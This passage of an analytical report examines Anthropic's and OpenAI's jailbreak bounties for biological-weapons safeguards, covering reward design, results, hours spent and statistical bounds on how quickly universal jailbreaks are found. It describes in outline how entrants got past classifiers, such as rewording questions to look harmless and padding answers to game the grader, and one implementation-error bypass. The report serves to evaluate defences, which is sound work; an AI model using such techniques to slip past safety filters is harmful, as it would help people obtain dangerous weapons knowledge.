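Sharma and colleagues argue for targeting universal jailbreaks because a novice would need help with many steps. They illustrate this with a simple model in which every step of a process must succeed. Their most successful entrant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so they assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. An attacker who needs ten detailed answers would then have about a 0.6% chance of getting them all, which supports Anthropic's choice of target. But someone who already knows most of the process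 and needs only two would have a 36% chance, which supports Willison.

The model also assumes that all steps are equally difficult and independent, and Sharma and colleagues present it only as an illustration. The wide variation between their target questions suggests that real steps differ in difficulty. A partial jailbreak that helps with the one step where attackers usually get stuck could be more dangerous than one that answers eight easy questions.

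Willison was responding to the blog post in which Anthropic mentioned a reward of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak but not the smaller payments for partial ones. Those payments resolve much of his objection to the 2024 bounty, because they gave entrants a reason to report the gaps he was worried about. His objection still applies to the demo, where Anthropic soon offered prizes only for a full set of answers. Anthropic later moved further from his position by cutting the rewards for less universal attacks, although it still paid for them.

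OpenAI's discretionary awards give entrants a weaker incentive to report partial jailbreaks. OpenAI can pay well for an especially serious one, which an award based only on the number of questions answered might undervalue. But it names no minimum award and no threshold for a "partial win", so an entrant cannot count on being paid. A published minimum for each question, with a higher rate for the most dangerous ones, would give entrants a clearer reason to report partial jailbreaks without making them worth as much as universal ones.

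## What has each company reported, and what do the results show?

Anthropic has published detailed results from its bounties up to January 2026. No results from OpenAI's bio bounties have turned up, though OpenAI has described other tests of its biological safeguards.

### Anthropic's 2024 bounty

Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the first bounty. Sharma and colleagues received 113 reports, and none contained answers to all ten target questions with even half the unguarded model's detail. Nine reports met this standard on more than six questions. A stricter standard required answers to match the unguarded model's detail, and no report met it on more than five questions. Anthropic paid $95,000, including almost $3,000 to entrants who answered surveys about the hours they spent.

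Entrants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the system, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Sharma and colleagues divided the programme into short time slots, counted the slots in which each person used the system, and calibrated the total against the survey answers. They warn that self-reported hours may have inflated the estimate. The "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's summary is a conservative figure based on the low end of the interval.

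The prototype stopped attacks partly by refusing a large share of all traffic, including about 44% of ordinary traffic. Anthropic later trained filters on the same subject that refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. When tested on a sample of the bounty's attacks, these filters blocked more than the prototype did. But the entrants had not designed those attacks to beat the newer filters, and Sharma and colleagues caution that the comparison may not be fully representative.

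Many of the high scores also overstated what entrants had achieved. In the most successful reports, entrants reworded questions until they looked harmless, or drew out very long answers that collected rubric points through volume. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the grading was the weakest part of the system and that entrants had mostly exploited it. When they ran a 10% sample of the entrants' queries on an unguarded model, only about 16% produced a passing answer, probably because the rewording had changed what the questions meant. Ordinary safety training reduced the figure to 14%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%.

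One report did appear to answer everything, but it relied on an implementation error rather than on beating the filters. Leaving it out makes sense in a test of the classifiers, but a real attacker would not care which part had failed. Anthropic also found in later rounds that infrastructure bugs could create effective jailbreaks.

### The public demo

Before the demo, Anthropic ran automated attacks on improved classifiers for chemical weapons and found that no single technique got answers to all ten test questions. Human attackers did better against the demo's filters, which also covered chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 exchanges and about 3,700 hours of work. Their chart shows 339 people passing the first question, so the count may exclude people who tried but never passed it.

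Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants, one of them a team of two, passed them on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged one participant's jailbreak universal and another's borderline. The other two got detailed answers to every question, but their methods did not meet the contest's definition of universal.

Valen Tagliabue won the advertised $10,000 prize for being the first to pass all eight questions, and the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova won the advertised $20,000 prize for the first universal jailbreak. Anthropic then also rewarded the other two successful participants, which brought the total to $55,000. Those two received $25,000 between them, an average of $12,500 each, which is more than the advertised prize for passing first. Anthropic has not said how it divided that $25,000.

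Anthropic also disclosed that the automated grader had refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for the fourth question. About 1% of the refused answers to that question would have passed if Anthropic had rerun the grading with extra decoding steps and an unguarded model. Most people affected submitted again. Anthropic regraded the work of two people who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth, and still announced four winners.

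Anthropic left the demo's classifiers unchanged all week, so participants could keep refining an attack against them. In this important respect, the demo was easier to beat than a live product.

### What Anthropic paid per hour

| | 2024 bounty | Public demo |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 (3,242 to 7,417) | About 3,700 |
| Average hours per participant | 26 | 11 |
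| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Payment per hour | About $20 ($13 to $29) | About $15 |

Hardly anyone earned close to these averages. In the demo, four entries won all the money and the other 335 participants earned nothing. Anthropic probably spread the 2024 payments more widely, because it paid for partial success, but it has not published how many people it paid.

The hourly figures also leave out work that the usage logs could not capture, such as reading about earlier attacks or planning new ones. They understate what an hour of testing cost Anthropic because they exclude its spending on staff, computing and HackerOne's services. Some participants may have wanted recognition or early access more than money, especially in the first two days of the demo, when Anthropic offered no prize.

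### Results from the later rounds

In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), Anthropic reports human attacks on four more systems. The first two are probably the ones tested in the May 2025 bounties, since they protected the same models. An "exchange classifier" reads the model's answer together with the user's question.

| System | Model protected | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks reported in the bounty |
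|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Single exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | None, at detail similar to the unguarded model's |
| Production system (probe, then classifier) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | None |

Entrants estimated that the four universal jailbreaks of the first system took an average of 27 hours to find. The one universal jailbreak of the second system took 100 hours. All five got answers to every question, with half as much detail as the unguarded model's answers.

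Anthropic's finding of zero universal jailbreaks is weaker for the third system than for the production system, because it used a different standard. For the third system, it says that no jailbreak answered all the questions in detail *similar* to an unguarded model's, so one of the five high-risk attacks could have answered them all with half the detail. Anthropic rules out such a jailbreak for the production system.

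The third result is weaker still because, according to a footnote, expert red-teamers working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks in that system, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Bounty participants had made 569,000 queries without finding one. Anthropic thanks the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking various versions of its filters, but it does not say who found these jailbreaks.

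Anthropic prefers to compare the systems by high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries, since the amount of testing varied so much. That rate fell from 0.0187 for the first system to 0.0051 for the production system. The trend is encouraging, but the counts are very small. If the production system had been as vulnerable as the third one, 198,000 queries would have yielded 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with a roughly even chance of one or none. The evidence that it improved on the first system is stronger, because at the first system's rate the chance of one or none would have been only about 12%.

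The evidence on universal jailbreaks is even weaker. Entrants found four in 695,000 queries against the first system, or about 1.1 per 198,000. An equally vulnerable system would have had about a one-in-three chance of getting through the production round without a universal jailbreak. These calculations assume that every query has the same small chance of success. The real uncertainty is greater because the rounds had different entrants, questions and rewards. The figures also predate the bounties Anthropic ran from April to September 2026.

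### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI's invitations set out the terms of its bio bounties but do not give the number of entrants or submissions, or mention any winners or payments. These details have not turned up in news coverage either, or in the accounts of biological safeguard testing in OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Someone may still have succeeded, since under OpenAI's April 2026 terms a winner could not have announced the finding without breaking the NDA.

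OpenAI doubled the reward on 9 July, while the GPT-5.5 round was still running. This is weak evidence that nobody had won by then, because it would have been odd to raise a first-finder prize that somebody had already won. But the new terms no longer mentioned being first, and OpenAI may have wanted a second jailbreak after paying for one.

Figures from OpenAI's other programmes cannot fill this gap, because neither its public safety bounty nor its general bug bounty covers jailbreaks.

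OpenAI has reported other attacks on its biological safeguards, in less detail than Anthropic gives for its bounties. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes campaigns before launch in which expert red-teamers got the model itself to give answers it should have refused. A separate classifier identified the most serious jailbreaks, and the final safeguards blocked all the high-severity ones that OpenAI had verified. OpenAI does not say how many jailbreaks the experts found or how long they worked. It published the card on the day the GPT-5.5 bounty opened, so the card could not include results from that round.

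OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers more kinds of testing. Four private firms looked for jailbreaks through an interface that showed them which safeguard had blocked each attempt, and they found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI judged severity by how much forbidden help a jailbreak unlocked and how much it damaged the model's abilities. It explains the second criterion only for cybersecurity, so it is hard to tell how demanding the biological test was. OpenAI also ran automated attacks that used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours for the target model alone, but the additional jailbreaks it describes from its search for new techniques concerned software exploits.

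According to the same card, OpenAI tested its models, without their outer safeguards, on a fixed set of attacks designed to beat earlier versions. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3% of the attacks in the "severe" biology category, and GPT-6 Astra refused 98.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol's score is low partly because of how OpenAI chose the attacks, but it still suggests that GPT-5.6 relies heavily on its outer classifiers to stop entrants in the current bounty.

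OpenAI writes in the GPT-6 Astra card that universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model based on deep learning, and that it aims to make them slow and difficult to find. A bounty can test whether OpenAI has achieved this only if the organiser knows how much work participants put into the search.

### What a round without a winner can show

Suppose that entrants find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of *r* per hour. The chance of finding none in *T* hours is then e^(−*rT*). To get a 95% upper bound on the rate, we look for the value of *r* at which a round with no successes would happen only 5% of the time:

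e^(−*rT*) = 0.05, so *r* = ln(20)/*T* ≈ 3/*T*

Anthropic estimates that entrants spent 1,736 hours attacking the production system. They found no universal jailbreak, so the upper bound on their success rate is 3/1,736, or one success per 579 hours. The 2024 bounty gives a bound of about one per 1,570 hours, or one per 1,080 if we use the low end of the estimated hours. OpenAI hasn't published its entrants' hours or number of successes, so nobody outside the company can calculate a bound for its rounds.

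Even taken at face value, 579 hours is not a long time. One person working 40 hours a week would work that many hours in under 15 weeks, and a team of ten in about a week and a half. The bound means that the data are hard to reconcile with a shorter average time to find a jailbreak, though any single jailbreak could take less.

A round with a winner can give a tighter upper bound on the rate of universal jailbreaks than a round without one. The demo produced one clear universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. The same method, adjusted for a single success, gives an upper bound of about one per 780 hours, which is lower than the production system's one per 579 hours. This doesn't show that the production system is weaker, because it was tested for less than half as many hours. A report that no universal jailbreak was found is therefore a poor guide to robustness unless it also gives the hours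 of testing.

The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful, mainly because skill is so uneven. If only 5% of the 1,736 hours came from people capable of finding a universal jailbreak, those people would have worked for 87 hours, and the bound for them would be one success per 29 hours. The other 95% of the hours would provide almost no evidence about the attackers who matter most. Two results show that this worry is realistic. Experts outside the bounty beat Anthropic's third system. In a different field, the GPT-5.5 card reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards with six hours of expert work.

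Success also depends on how long the same person keeps trying. Attackers learn from each failure, so the fiftieth hour is probably more productive than the first. In the demo, all four successes came in the last two of seven days. If success had been equally likely every day, the chance of that would have been less than 1%. The prizes, announced on the third day, may have attracted stronger participants or persuaded others to persist, but accumulated learning is an obvious explanation too. This affects how to interpret the 2024 result, because active entrants averaged 26 hours each. Many people working 26 hours each may never find a jailbreak that one person would find in 100 hours, which is how long it took to jailbreak the single exchange classifier.

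Weak incentives also make the bound less reliable. The formula counts jailbreaks that people found, but a company only knows about those they reported. Someone who thinks a working method is worth more than the reward can keep it or sell it, and the round will look the same as one in which nobody succeeded. A modest reward may also lead the best attackers to stay away or give up early. Anthropic's higher maximum reward in the last two rounds described in its paper should have helped, but a result of zero jailbreaks doesn't show whether the increase was enough.

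Finally, the bound applies only to the questions that entrants had to answer, and Anthropic changed half of them before testing the third and fourth systems. A universal jailbreak has to work on every question, so a single difficult replacement could make an otherwise universal jailbreak partial. The drop from five universal jailbreaks in the first two systems to none reported in the next two could therefore be partly due to the new questions as well as the better filters. But entrants could practise on the old questions, which should have made success more likely. Running the old attacks on the new questions against the old filters would help to separate these effects.
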